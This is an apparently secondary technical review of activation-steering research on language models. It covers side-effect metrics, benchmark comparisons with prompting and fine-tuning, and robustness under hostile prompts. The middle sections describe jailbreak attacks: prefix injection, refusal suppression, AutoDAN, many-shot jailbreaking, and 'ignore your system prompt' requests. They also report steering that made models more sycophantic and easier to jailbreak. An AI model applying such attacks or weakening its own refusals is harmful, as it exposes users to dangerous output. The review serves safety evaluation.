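The comparison covers five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. CAA, PCA and LAT each add a direction to the activations. CAA uses a difference in means, PCA uses the direction in which the activations vary most, and LAT uses the direction in which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most. DIM and ACE also find a difference in means, but DIM removes the part of the activation along that direction and ACE resets it.

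Each dataset gives a score between 0 and 1. Let y be the unsteered score and y′ the steered one. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining room for improvement that steering closes, averaged over the datasets for the target:

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement is the root-mean-square change over all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²)

If steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.80, effectiveness is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If the scores on four other datasets change by 0, 0, 0 and −0.2, the mean of the squares is 0.04/4 = 0.01, so entanglement is 0.1. Very different side effects can have the same entanglement:

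| Changes on other datasets | Entanglement |
|---|---|
| One of four falls by 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All four fall by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All four rise by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of sixteen falls by 0.4 | 0.1 |

Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts the same as a loss. Averaging makes a severe loss on one dataset look smaller when the benchmark includes many other datasets that didn't change. Any single score for side effects, including the composite score in Yang and colleagues' benchmark SteerScope, depends on which tests go into it. Orthogonality in goal-space also combines all the unrequested changes into one number.

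Siu and colleagues partly solve the problem of direction by splitting entanglement into harm and benefit:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

Harmful changes accounted for 84.3 per cent of the total squared change. The counts were more even, with 515 harmful changes, 343 beneficial ones and 132 cases of no change, so the harmful changes were larger on average. This calculation leaves out political views, for which neither direction is clearly harmful.

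### Why the ratio can mislead

To compare trade-offs, Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement. A weak method can score well on this ratio if its entanglement is low enough. LAT scored 7.05 for reducing bias in Gemma, close to ACE's 7.91 for suppressing refusal in Llama. But ACE closed more than half of the available gap, while no method closed as much as a fifth of the gap for bias. LAT's ratio is high because its entanglement was at most 0.03 (0.2/7.05). Siu and colleagues also note that LAT's high ratios on bias come with low effectiveness.

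The two halves of the ratio also use different scales. Effectiveness is the gain on the target as a share of the largest gain possible, while entanglement is a plain change in score. Suppose a model scores 0.95 out of 1 on the target, and steering raises this to 0.97 but lowers every other score by 0.02. Effectiveness is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, entanglement is 0.02 and the ratio is 20, although the model gained 2 points on one test and lost 2 points on each of the others. This raises the ratio most for targets with high unsteered scores, such as bias in these models.

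Negative ratios are even harder to interpret. If two methods both move the target the wrong way, with an effectiveness of −0.1, the one with more side effects gets the better score, because an entanglement of 0.2 gives a ratio of −0.5 and an entanglement of 0.05 gives −2. Several published ratios are negative, including ACE's −0.96 for hallucination in Gemma.

The full ranking of methods by this ratio is less stable across three sizes of Qwen than Siu and colleagues report. LAT has the best ratio for bias at every size, but DIM goes from the worst of the five methods on the smallest model (−2.75) to second best on the largest (6.88).

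### Which behaviours changed most?

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, averaged over the methods and the three models. Political views are again left out.

| What Siu and colleagues measured | When suppressing refusal | When reducing hallucination | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
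| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviours changed most overall, with the score falling by 76 per cent in the worst case. Suppressing refusal had the widest effects. It made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations, and 99 per cent of the squared change in social behaviours was harmful. It also lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26 per cent. Its effect on explicit bias ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

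About 70 per cent of the squared change in epistemic integrity was an improvement, so it would be mostly wrong to read the 6.6 as damage.

When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting a supplied text, Gemma's answers to political questions shifted to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering to reduce hallucination produced shifts of between 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right. These figures are based on the probabilities of the two answer options, because Llama's steered versions gave no valid answer to about two thirds of the political questions. The figures may therefore not reflect what the models would write about politics.

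The social-behaviour results are less precise than the others. Each social-behaviour dataset has only about 110 prompts. In earlier tests, the LLM judge also agreed less with people on such behaviours, with an average kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 for two of the other judged datasets. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends rather than exact measurements.

### Is reasoning really unaffected?

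*SteeringSafety* found that steering barely changed reasoning, which seems to conflict with the large losses on MMLU and GSM8K. The results probably differ because of the tests used and the strength of steering.

In *SteeringSafety*, models answered the reasoning questions with a single letter, without working through them first. Steering could do more harm on a maths problem that takes several steps, because it can cause a mistake at any token, and one early mistake can spoil the final answer. On some tests, scores also couldn't fall much further. Unsteered Llama, for example, scored 26.1 per cent on the long-context reasoning test, about what guessing would give.

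Siu and colleagues also discarded settings that changed the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, before choosing among the rest. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, and set the limit at 0.1. In the earlier example, swapping the probabilities of "Hey" and "Dear", 73 and 27 per cent, gives a divergence of 0.46, far above the limit. Without this filter, steering was more effective for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

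### Steering only when a condition is met

Steering only on relevant prompts can also reduce side effects. Conditional steering compares a prompt's activations with a reference vector and applies the intervention only if the similarity passes a threshold. For refusal suppression, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings and added little entanglement.

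It worked less well for bias. The bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that Siu and colleagues used to set the threshold, so the condition was often met when it shouldn't have been. Even for hallucination, it didn't stop Llama from becoming more willing to comply with harmful requests, much more explicitly biased and worse at moral dilemmas.

The lower entanglement doesn't mean the vector itself has become more precise. Suppose a vector lowers an unrelated score by 0.2 when it is always on. If the condition is met on only a tenth of the prompts in that dataset, the score falls by about 0.02, but each affected answer is as bad as before. Entanglement also doesn't measure side effects on the target prompts, where steering remains on. For example, the benchmark wouldn't detect that a model giving fewer false answers to factual questions had become more sycophantic in those same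 answers.

### How common are side effects?

Squaring also makes random changes add to entanglement instead of cancelling out. To distinguish a particular vector's effect from general disturbance, researchers can steer along a random direction and see how much changes.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a study of 67 behaviours such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal strictness. They built difference-in-means vectors for two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. Each model wrote about 128,000 steered texts from 96 prompts, and an LLM judge graded every text on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

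For each pair of behaviours, Ong and colleagues calculated how the grade for one changed as they steered the other more strongly. This applies the slope definition of steerability to behaviours they weren't trying to steer. They multiplied each slope by the width of the range of steering factors to get the total change.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. That control was small and used a single random seed, but the gap is so wide that general disturbance is unlikely to explain most of the effects.

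Many of the side effects were modest. The study was large enough to detect changes of about 0.1 points, and only 7 per cent of the significant effects in the smaller Gemma model exceeded half a point, compared with 22 to 23 per cent in the other two models. The largest effect in the smaller Gemma model was more than a full point and occurred when steering toward clear explanations of policies made the model show more initiative.

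These effects also occurred in text that passed a fluency check. Ong and colleagues used only steering factors at which every sampled text had little repetition and a perplexity no more than 20 per cent above normal. This is direct evidence that checking fluency isn't enough to detect changes in behaviour.

The number of side effects overstates how many separate things changed. A single pattern, from short answers to elaborate ones with more examples and explanation, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. A vector that makes answers more elaborate will therefore affect many of the 67 grades at once. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern.

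We should also be cautious when concluding which behaviours changed. A second LLM judge agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the study's authors rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's grades, the rank correlation between the author's ratings and those grades reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

### Can side effects be predicted?

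The similarity in direction between two steering vectors only weakly predicts how each affects the other's target behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared 1,176 combinations of vector, behaviour, layer and model, and found a rank correlation of 0.29 between similarity and effect. When the study ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04.

One reason, according to Ong and colleagues, is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects often aren't. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly for those pairs.

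Their own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. From ordinary unsteered text, they fit a linear map W that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one. They also train a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's grade from the later activation. The forecast for steering along v is:

forecast = (Wv)·r

Suppose W turns a formality vector into (0.5, 1.0) at the later layer, and the conciseness probe is (0.4, −0.6). The forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.6 = −0.4, so steering toward formality should make answers less concise. Making this forecast requires only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered texts and no steered ones.

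A probe's reading can change even when the text doesn't, so Ong and colleagues checked the forecasts against the judge's grades of steered text. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours that their probes could detect reliably. For behaviours held out from the measurements, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

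The strongest tenth of forecasts had the right sign 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity did almost as well, at 66 to 75 per cent. When Ong and colleagues compared the two methods on the same pairs of behaviours, the forecast was only 1 to 4 percentage points better, a difference that could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer benefit is that it also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering vector.

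The forecast is much less useful for finding the largest side effects. The strongest tenth of forecasts included only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest tenth of measured effects. Choosing behaviours by how much they had changed on average under earlier steering worked better. When researchers picked five behaviours to check for each vector, 42 to 54 per cent of the picks based on these averages were among the largest effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent of those based on the forecast. Developers need to steer the model many times to obtain the averages, but can then reuse them for each new vector.

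### Do prompting and fine-tuning have the same side effects?

There is much less evidence about the side effects of prompting. In the comparison by Sprejer and colleagues, the prompts had little effect of any kind. Anthropic ran preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, which it describes as limited. It found that prompts had "sensitivity and specificity profiles comparable to feature steering", which suggests that prompts also affected the topic they weren't meant to change. In Chang and colleagues' tests in goal-space, prompts that asked only for harder text usually made it more formal too.

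Fine-tuning can have side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic or less fair, and others in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made them more sycophantic or less truthful. But those studies used different models, targets and tests, so they can't show whether fine-tuning causes more side effects than a steering vector with the same effect on the target. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu counted, which are a form of lost ability, can't show this either.

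The formulas for effectiveness and entanglement use only scores from before and after a change, so researchers could apply them unchanged to prompts and fine-tuned models as well as steering vectors. For the most informative comparison, researchers would first adjust each method to the same effectiveness on the same target, then report the change on every other dataset separately. For prompts, they could compare the 67 grades with and without the prompt instead of using Ong and colleagues' slopes.

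## Does control hold under hostile prompts?

Researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to two kinds of hostile prompt. Suppose a company uses a vector to steer its assistant toward formal English. If a user tells the assistant to drop the formality, a robust method keeps the style formal. If a user disguises a request for something dangerous, a robust method does not make the model more likely to comply. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

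### Testing one fixed setting under pressure

*FaithSteer-BENCH* mainly tests persistence. It covers six models, eight behaviours and four methods (CAA, ITI and two that use PCA). Every question is multiple-choice, and the main score is the average probability of the target answer. The researchers use separate calibration questions to choose one operating point for each method and model, then keep it for every test, because someone who deploys a steering vector can't retune it for each attack.

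Five of the six stress tests change the prompt through role framing, an added rule about the model's stance, reworded templates, translation into Chinese, or encoded text. The sixth rebuilds the vector from fewer examples. These tests are harsher than a switch to ordinary new prompts, but milder than a determined attack because none of the prompts is tailored to a particular method.

The results go through three pass/fail gates:

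- Control: on clean prompts, the target answer must have an average probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered baseline. Accuracy must also rise by at least 0.05, and a measure of variance must stay at or below 0.020.
- Utility: accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 0.02.
- Robustness: in the worst stress test, the score must be at least 80 per cent of the clean score.

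Only CAA and ITI went through all six stress tests, and only for refusal. Each was tested on four models, and all eight method-model pairs fail the control gate. CAA passes the utility gate on all four models and ITI on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passes the robustness gate.

Some of these failures depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose by inspecting development data. Different thresholds would change the verdicts. For example, CAA on Gemma-7B raises the probability of the target answer from 0.42 to 0.58 and meets every control requirement except the minimum of 0.70.

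The hallucination results show how much the scores move. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for CAA.

| Model | Unsteered, clean | Steered, clean | Role framing | Reworded template | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
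| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

On Llama-2-7B, role framing seems to remove more than half of the gain from steering. However, the clean hallucination figures for this model may be wrong, because they are identical to its corrigibility figures for the unsteered model and all four methods. With vectors built from a tenth of the examples, CAA scores 0.69 on clean hallucination questions and one of the PCA methods scores 0.70. That PCA method's reported score with all the examples is 0.36, and it would be odd for less data to help that much. If the true clean score for CAA is nearer 0.69, role framing hardly weakened it.

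### The missing baseline

*FaithSteer-BENCH* measures retention as a ratio of two steered scores:

retention = stressed score / clean score

The retention ratio doesn't subtract the score the model would have had without steering. CAA on Qwen has a retention of 0.53/0.52, or 102 per cent, under role framing, but steering had raised the score by only 0.06. A vector with no effect would have a retention of 100 per cent on any prompt that didn't change the model's answers.

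A better measure is the share of the steering effect that survives, as in the tests with new prompts:

retained effect = (steered − unsteered, under stress) / (steered − unsteered, clean)

Suppose steering raises a score from 0.60 to 0.80 on clean prompts. Under role framing, the unsteered model scores 0.70 and the steered one 0.72. Retention is 0.72/0.80, or 90 per cent, while the retained effect is 0.02/0.20, or 10 per cent. Like relative steerability, the retained effect becomes unstable when the effect on clean prompts is close to zero, as it is for Qwen.

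*FaithSteer-BENCH* doesn't report unsteered scores under stress, so nobody can calculate the retained effect from the published results. The missing scores seem likely to matter. On the refusal questions, role framing raised all four methods' scores on Llama-2-13B by 0.11 to 0.13. Four different vectors are unlikely to have become stronger by nearly the same amount, so the framing itself probably pushed the model toward the target answer.

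### When the model may not understand the question

Encoded text caused the most consistent losses, with steered scores falling to between 0.46 and 0.51 for both behaviours and all four models. The researchers interpret this as brittleness in the steering, but a model that couldn't decode the question and guessed between two answers would be expected to score about the same. One check would be to give the unsteered model encoded questions with obvious answers. If it gets half of them wrong, the test doesn't measure steering.

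Guessing also makes retention depend almost entirely on the clean score. On the hallucination questions, retention under encoding is 98 per cent for Qwen, which steering barely affected, and 61 per cent for Gemma-7B, which had the highest clean score. A score of 0.5 meets the 80 per cent retention threshold only if the clean score is 0.625 or lower, but the control gate requires a clean score of at least 0.70. So no steering method can be expected to pass both gates if the model guesses on encoded questions.

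The only robustness pass, CAA on Gemma-7B, fits this pattern. It scored 0.58 on clean refusal questions and 0.48 on encoded ones, so it retained 83 per cent of its score. Measured against the clean baseline of 0.42, however, only 0.06 of the original 0.16 gain remains. CAA on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 on clean prompts to 0.51 and failed. The benchmark shows that a good result on clean prompts doesn't guarantee a good result on altered ones, but it can't be used to determine how much control any of the methods lost.

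### Does steering outlast a prompt?

*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, helped establish steering along directions found in a model's activations, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* draws on it for its PCA methods. Later papers went further, claiming that internal steering withstands attacks better than a written instruction.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested this with a method called Steering Target Atoms (STA). STA runs safe and unsafe answers through a sparse autoencoder and keeps the features that are both more strongly and more often active on the safe answers. It then combines their directions into one steering vector. The main test, SafeEdit, covers 48 jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail to produce unsafe output. These are the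 results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Defence rate | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Automatically written prompt | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| CAA | 91.5% | 75.2% |
| STA | 95.8% | 71.7% |

CAA raised the defence rate by 21 percentage points over the unsteered model, and the better prompt raised it by 8. On RealToxicPrompts, which has no jailbreaks, the unsteered model already scored 97 per cent and every method scored between 98 and 100. The difference between steering and prompting therefore appeared only under attack, but the easier test left almost no room for improvement.

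A weak prompt would make any vector look robust by comparison. Wang and colleagues tried each prompt in several positions and reported the best result. They also converted the prompts into vectors by taking the difference between activations with and without the prompt, and these vectors defended better than the original prompts. This is stronger evidence, because both versions start from the same instruction. But only the vector has a steering factor that someone can turn up. The comparison also doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, since neither GSM8K nor MMLU measures this.

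Extreme settings also produced perfect defence rates, but they damaged the text. Fluency dropped sharply when the factor was above 5. When it was below −8, which steers toward *unsafe* behaviour, the model could only repeat harmless tokens.

Steering's advantage over prompts doesn't extend to fine-tuning. Two kinds of fine-tuning did better than steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma but worse on the version without instruction tuning.

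### Telling the model to ignore its instructions

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a defence can keep a concept out of a model's answers. Its method, RePS, trains a vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the answer with the concept more likely, and removing the vector's direction from the activations should make the answer without it more likely.

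The suppression score uses the three grades from *AxBench*, with the concept grade reversed so that 2 means the concept is absent. The researchers first used requests that a language model had rewritten to draw out the concept. Then they had users tell the model being tested outright to ignore its system prompt.

| Test | Model | Prompt before the request | Prompt after the request | RePS vector |
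|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that invite the concept | Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | – | 1.035 |
| Requests that invite the concept | Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | – | 1.031 |
| User says to ignore the prompt | Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| User says to ignore the prompt | Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Prompting outperforms the alternatives on the first test but falls far behind them on the second. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that attacks telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions worked better on larger models. They suggest that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following this one.

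The upper and lower rows come from different tests, so the ratio between them, about a third for the prompt on the 12B model, doesn't show how much of its effect the prompt kept. The first test uses 100 concepts taken from SAE features, while the second uses 20 rules about the form of the answer and assigns the concept grade by fixed rules instead of a judge. The second test may simply be harder. It also has no unsteered baseline, so the earlier problem with retention applies here in another form.

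The attack also targets only the system prompt. The user's message tells the model to ignore that text, but a steering vector isn't text, so the instruction doesn't apply to it. In a fairer test, the attacker would know which defence is in place and look for requests that get past the vector.

Results were closer under many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the request but only about as well as one placed after it. Under the other attack, placing the system prompt after the request had worked less well than placing it before, so the best position depends on the attack. The model also tends to reveal a system prompt placed after the request.

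These studies support the fairly narrow conclusion that some vectors hold up better than some prompts when users attack the prompts, at least on the Gemma models tested.

### Does steering weaken other safeguards?

*SteeringSafety* found that steering for one purpose can change how a model handles harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added attacks to this kind of test in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They applied CAA vectors for nine behaviours, none chosen to affect refusal, to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, on 100 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The requests were either unaltered or combined with one of two simple attacks, prefix injection or refusal suppression.

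Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack, the change was typically below 15 points. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, as might be expected of a more agreeable model. But steering toward coordinating with other AIs lowered it, so a behaviour's name doesn't reliably predict how steering toward it will affect safety.

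The vector's angle to the refusal direction is a better guide. Li and colleagues calculated this direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Under prefix injection, a vector's cosine similarity with it correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the vector's effect on attack success in five of the six models. In the smallest model, the two had no clear relationship. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern also held under refusal suppression and without any attack.

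To test whether the overlap causes the damage, they subtracted it from each vector before steering:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. If r is (0, −1), its dot product with the toy model's formality vector (3, 4) is −4, so adding the formality vector pushes activations away from refusal. Subtracting −4 times r from the formality vector leaves (3, 0), which doesn't move activations along r.

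On the five larger models, removing the component along r reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 per cent. For Qwen-14B under prefix injection, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The angle predicts the change in attack success well, but the component along r accounts for only a small part of it. One likely reason is that refusal depends on several directions. Another is that later layers can restore the removed component.

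A steering vector that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model less useful by making it refuse harmless requests. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, made the Qwen models refuse many more of these requests.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) found that more than one steering method weakens resistance to jailbreaks. Linear probes and ReFT-r1 had the largest effects on the target but also greatly reduced this resistance. PartialOR had a moderate effect and reduced it less. As with other side effects, a method may look safer partly because it steers less.

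### Can the damage be removed?

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, try to remove the harmful part of a steering vector. Their method, CAST, learns which direction to subtract, rather than assuming that the harmful part lies along the known refusal direction. Subtracting the learned direction should restore refusals of harmful requests, with the constraints that the steered behaviour stays close to what the original vector produced and that refusals of harmless requests don't rise.

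The tests covered vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, using one kind of prompt without an attack and six with different attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate and the rate for the worst combination of behaviour and prompt, both at a steering factor of 1.

| | Qwen-7B, mean | Qwen-7B, worst | Qwen-14B, mean | Qwen-14B, worst | Llama-8B, mean | Llama-8B, worst |
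|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

With the original vectors, attacks on Llama-8B succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time on average, but half the time in the worst combination. Removing the refusal direction did not lower that worst-case rate, while CAST reduced it to 8.3 per cent. Averaged by model, the corrected vectors kept 88 to 113 per cent of the original effect on behaviour, so most of the loss of safety was separable from the intended effect.

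Both constraints were necessary. When Li and Kasneci removed them for the corrigibility vector on Llama-8B, attack success fell by another 2 points, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the steered behaviour collapsed.

The effect on safety also depends on the sign of the steering factor. On the Qwen models, steering toward the three behaviours weakened safety, while steering away from them mostly strengthened it. On Llama-8B, both directions could weaken it, so steering the model away from these behaviours could make it easier to jailbreak.

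Neither study ran the same test with a prompt, so we don't know whether prompting a model to be more self-aware would weaken its refusals as much as the vector does.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives only an upper bound

The measured damage depends heavily on which attacks researchers include, and testing only unaltered requests can make the damage look minor. With the original vectors at a factor of 1.5, the attack success rate on Qwen-14B rose by 5.2 points on unaltered requests, 14.2 with prefix injection, 33.0 with refusal suppression and 47.7 with AutoDAN, an automated attack.

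More generally, robustness to hostile users means performance against the best attack they can find. Researchers can only take the worst result among the attacks they tried:

worst result among tested attacks ≥ worst result among all possible attacks

Suppose a steered behaviour persists in 95, 80 and 60 per cent of answers under three attacks. Measured robustness is the lowest of these, 60 per cent. Further attacks can lower this figure but not raise it, so true robustness is at most 60 per cent, provided that the scoring is right and the sample is large enough. The scoring would be wrong if, for example, an attack used encoded text that the model couldn't read, because the score would fall without any loss of control.

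An average over attacks can rise when a weak attack is added. A fourth attack under which the behaviour persists 99 per cent of the time would raise the average from 78 to 84 per cent, although the system would be no safer. This is a good reason for *FaithSteer-BENCH* to base its verdict on the worst retention. On the refusal questions, ITI on Llama-2-13B has a mean retention of 98 per cent but a worst retention of 65 per cent.

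Testing on unfamiliar attacks makes the bound more informative but doesn't remove it. Li and Kasneci trained CAST with three kinds of attack and tested it on those and three others. Across all models and factors tested, no attack's success rate was more than 5 points higher than on the unsteered model. This is good evidence that the correction isn't specific to the attacks used in training. Someone who knew about the correction might still design an attack that works better than any of the six.

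## Which methods win in direct comparisons?

Prompting has beaten steering vectors in most direct comparisons. Its lead depends on the size of the model, how specific the target is, and whether the score counts side effects. Some newer methods produce the target more strongly than a prompt does.

### AxBench

*AxBench*, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, is the usual reference point. They tested prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The scores run from 0 to 2 and combine a judge's grades for the concept, the instruction and fluency. The table averages the scores from the two layers in each model.

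| Method | 2B model | 9B model | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT and prompting scored about the same. Prompting scored about 50 per cent higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while LoReFT scored only 8 per cent higher and LoRA scored lower.

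The average for full fine-tuning isn't comparable with the other averages because it covers only 20 concepts and the smaller 2B model. Training a separate copy of the model for every concept would have taken too many resources. On the 2B model, full fine-tuning scored about 0.04 less than LoReFT and slightly more than LoRA.

LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) also makes it harder to compare steering with fine-tuning, because it trains small corrections to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning, so their best steering method is ReFT-r1, which scores 0.35 below prompting. Counting LoReFT as steering would reduce that gap to 0.15.

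The averages also don't show how often one method beats another. Difference in means had a 45 per cent higher average than the SAE, but it won on only 58.7 per cent of concepts, with ties counted as half a win. Against the same SAE, ReFT-r1 won on 81.8 per cent and prompting on 94.5 per cent.

### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

An SAE feature can score badly because it steers poorly or because its description is wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions explained at least part of the result. *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026, tests this by replacing the descriptions with human-chosen labels.

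The labels are tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each post, the researchers calculated the share of tokens on which an SAE feature was active. A feature became a candidate for the label "baseball" if that share was high in posts with the tag and low in other posts. The researchers then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

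They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features and graded the results using the *AxBench* method. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. A random sample of 100 features with their original descriptions scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from an easier test.

Better labels explain only part of the result. The pipeline also found better features, since the selected features steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions.

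Prompting still scored higher. It also did better with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automatic description. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, which was scored on the original *AxBench* concepts and might also have done better on the simpler ones.

The two methods' concept grades were close with the new labels, so most of prompting's remaining lead probably comes from better instruction following and fluency. The researchers describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products. In their results, well-chosen SAE features steer much better than *AxBench* suggested, but not better than a prompt. This is a narrower claim than their subtitle, "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines".

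### Newer methods that catch up with prompting

Four newer methods narrow or close the gap, mostly by replacing a fixed vector with something that adapts to the target or the text.

RePS uses a fixed vector, whereas *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to generate the vector. This network takes as input a description of the target and, in the best version, the main model's activations on the user's request, so it can produce vectors for new concepts without further training.

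FLAS, the method of Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

next h = h + (T/N) × v(h, t, c)

Here v is the direction and speed that a trained network calculates from the current activation h, the time t and the description of the concept c. N is the number of steps, and T sets the total strength. If v never changed, the steps would add up to T × v, which is ordinary steering with v as the steering vector and T as the steering factor.

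Suppose T and N are both 2 and an activation starts at (2, 2). If the network first gives v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation moves to (2.6, 2.8). If the network then gives v = (1, 0), the activation ends at (3.6, 2.8). Repeating the first step would have taken it to (3.2, 3.6) instead.

Jin and colleagues compared these methods at layer 20, using scores from earlier papers for the older methods. New concepts are those that neither *HyperSteer* nor FLAS was trained on.

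| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| RePS | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
| *HyperSteer* | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

RePS beat ReFT-r1 on both models but did worse than prompting. *HyperSteer* narrowly beat prompting on its training concepts but clearly lost to it on new ones. FLAS won in all four columns using the same strength for every concept.

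The method's lead on new concepts was large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on the 9B model. The 95% confidence interval for its 2B score ran from 0.968 to 1.060. If the 9B score is about as uncertain, the 0.022 lead could be due to chance.

The repeated steps seem to help. With one step instead of three, the score on new concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837. FLAS needs a lot of training data. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, and in smaller experiments on the 2B model, it didn't overtake prompting until the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

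*Steer Like the LLM* starts by measuring how a steering prompt changes a model's activations, running the same response through the model with and without the prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations of some tokens a great deal and barely affected others, whereas a steering vector usually shifts every token's activations equally.

Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), imitates this pattern:

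h′ = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

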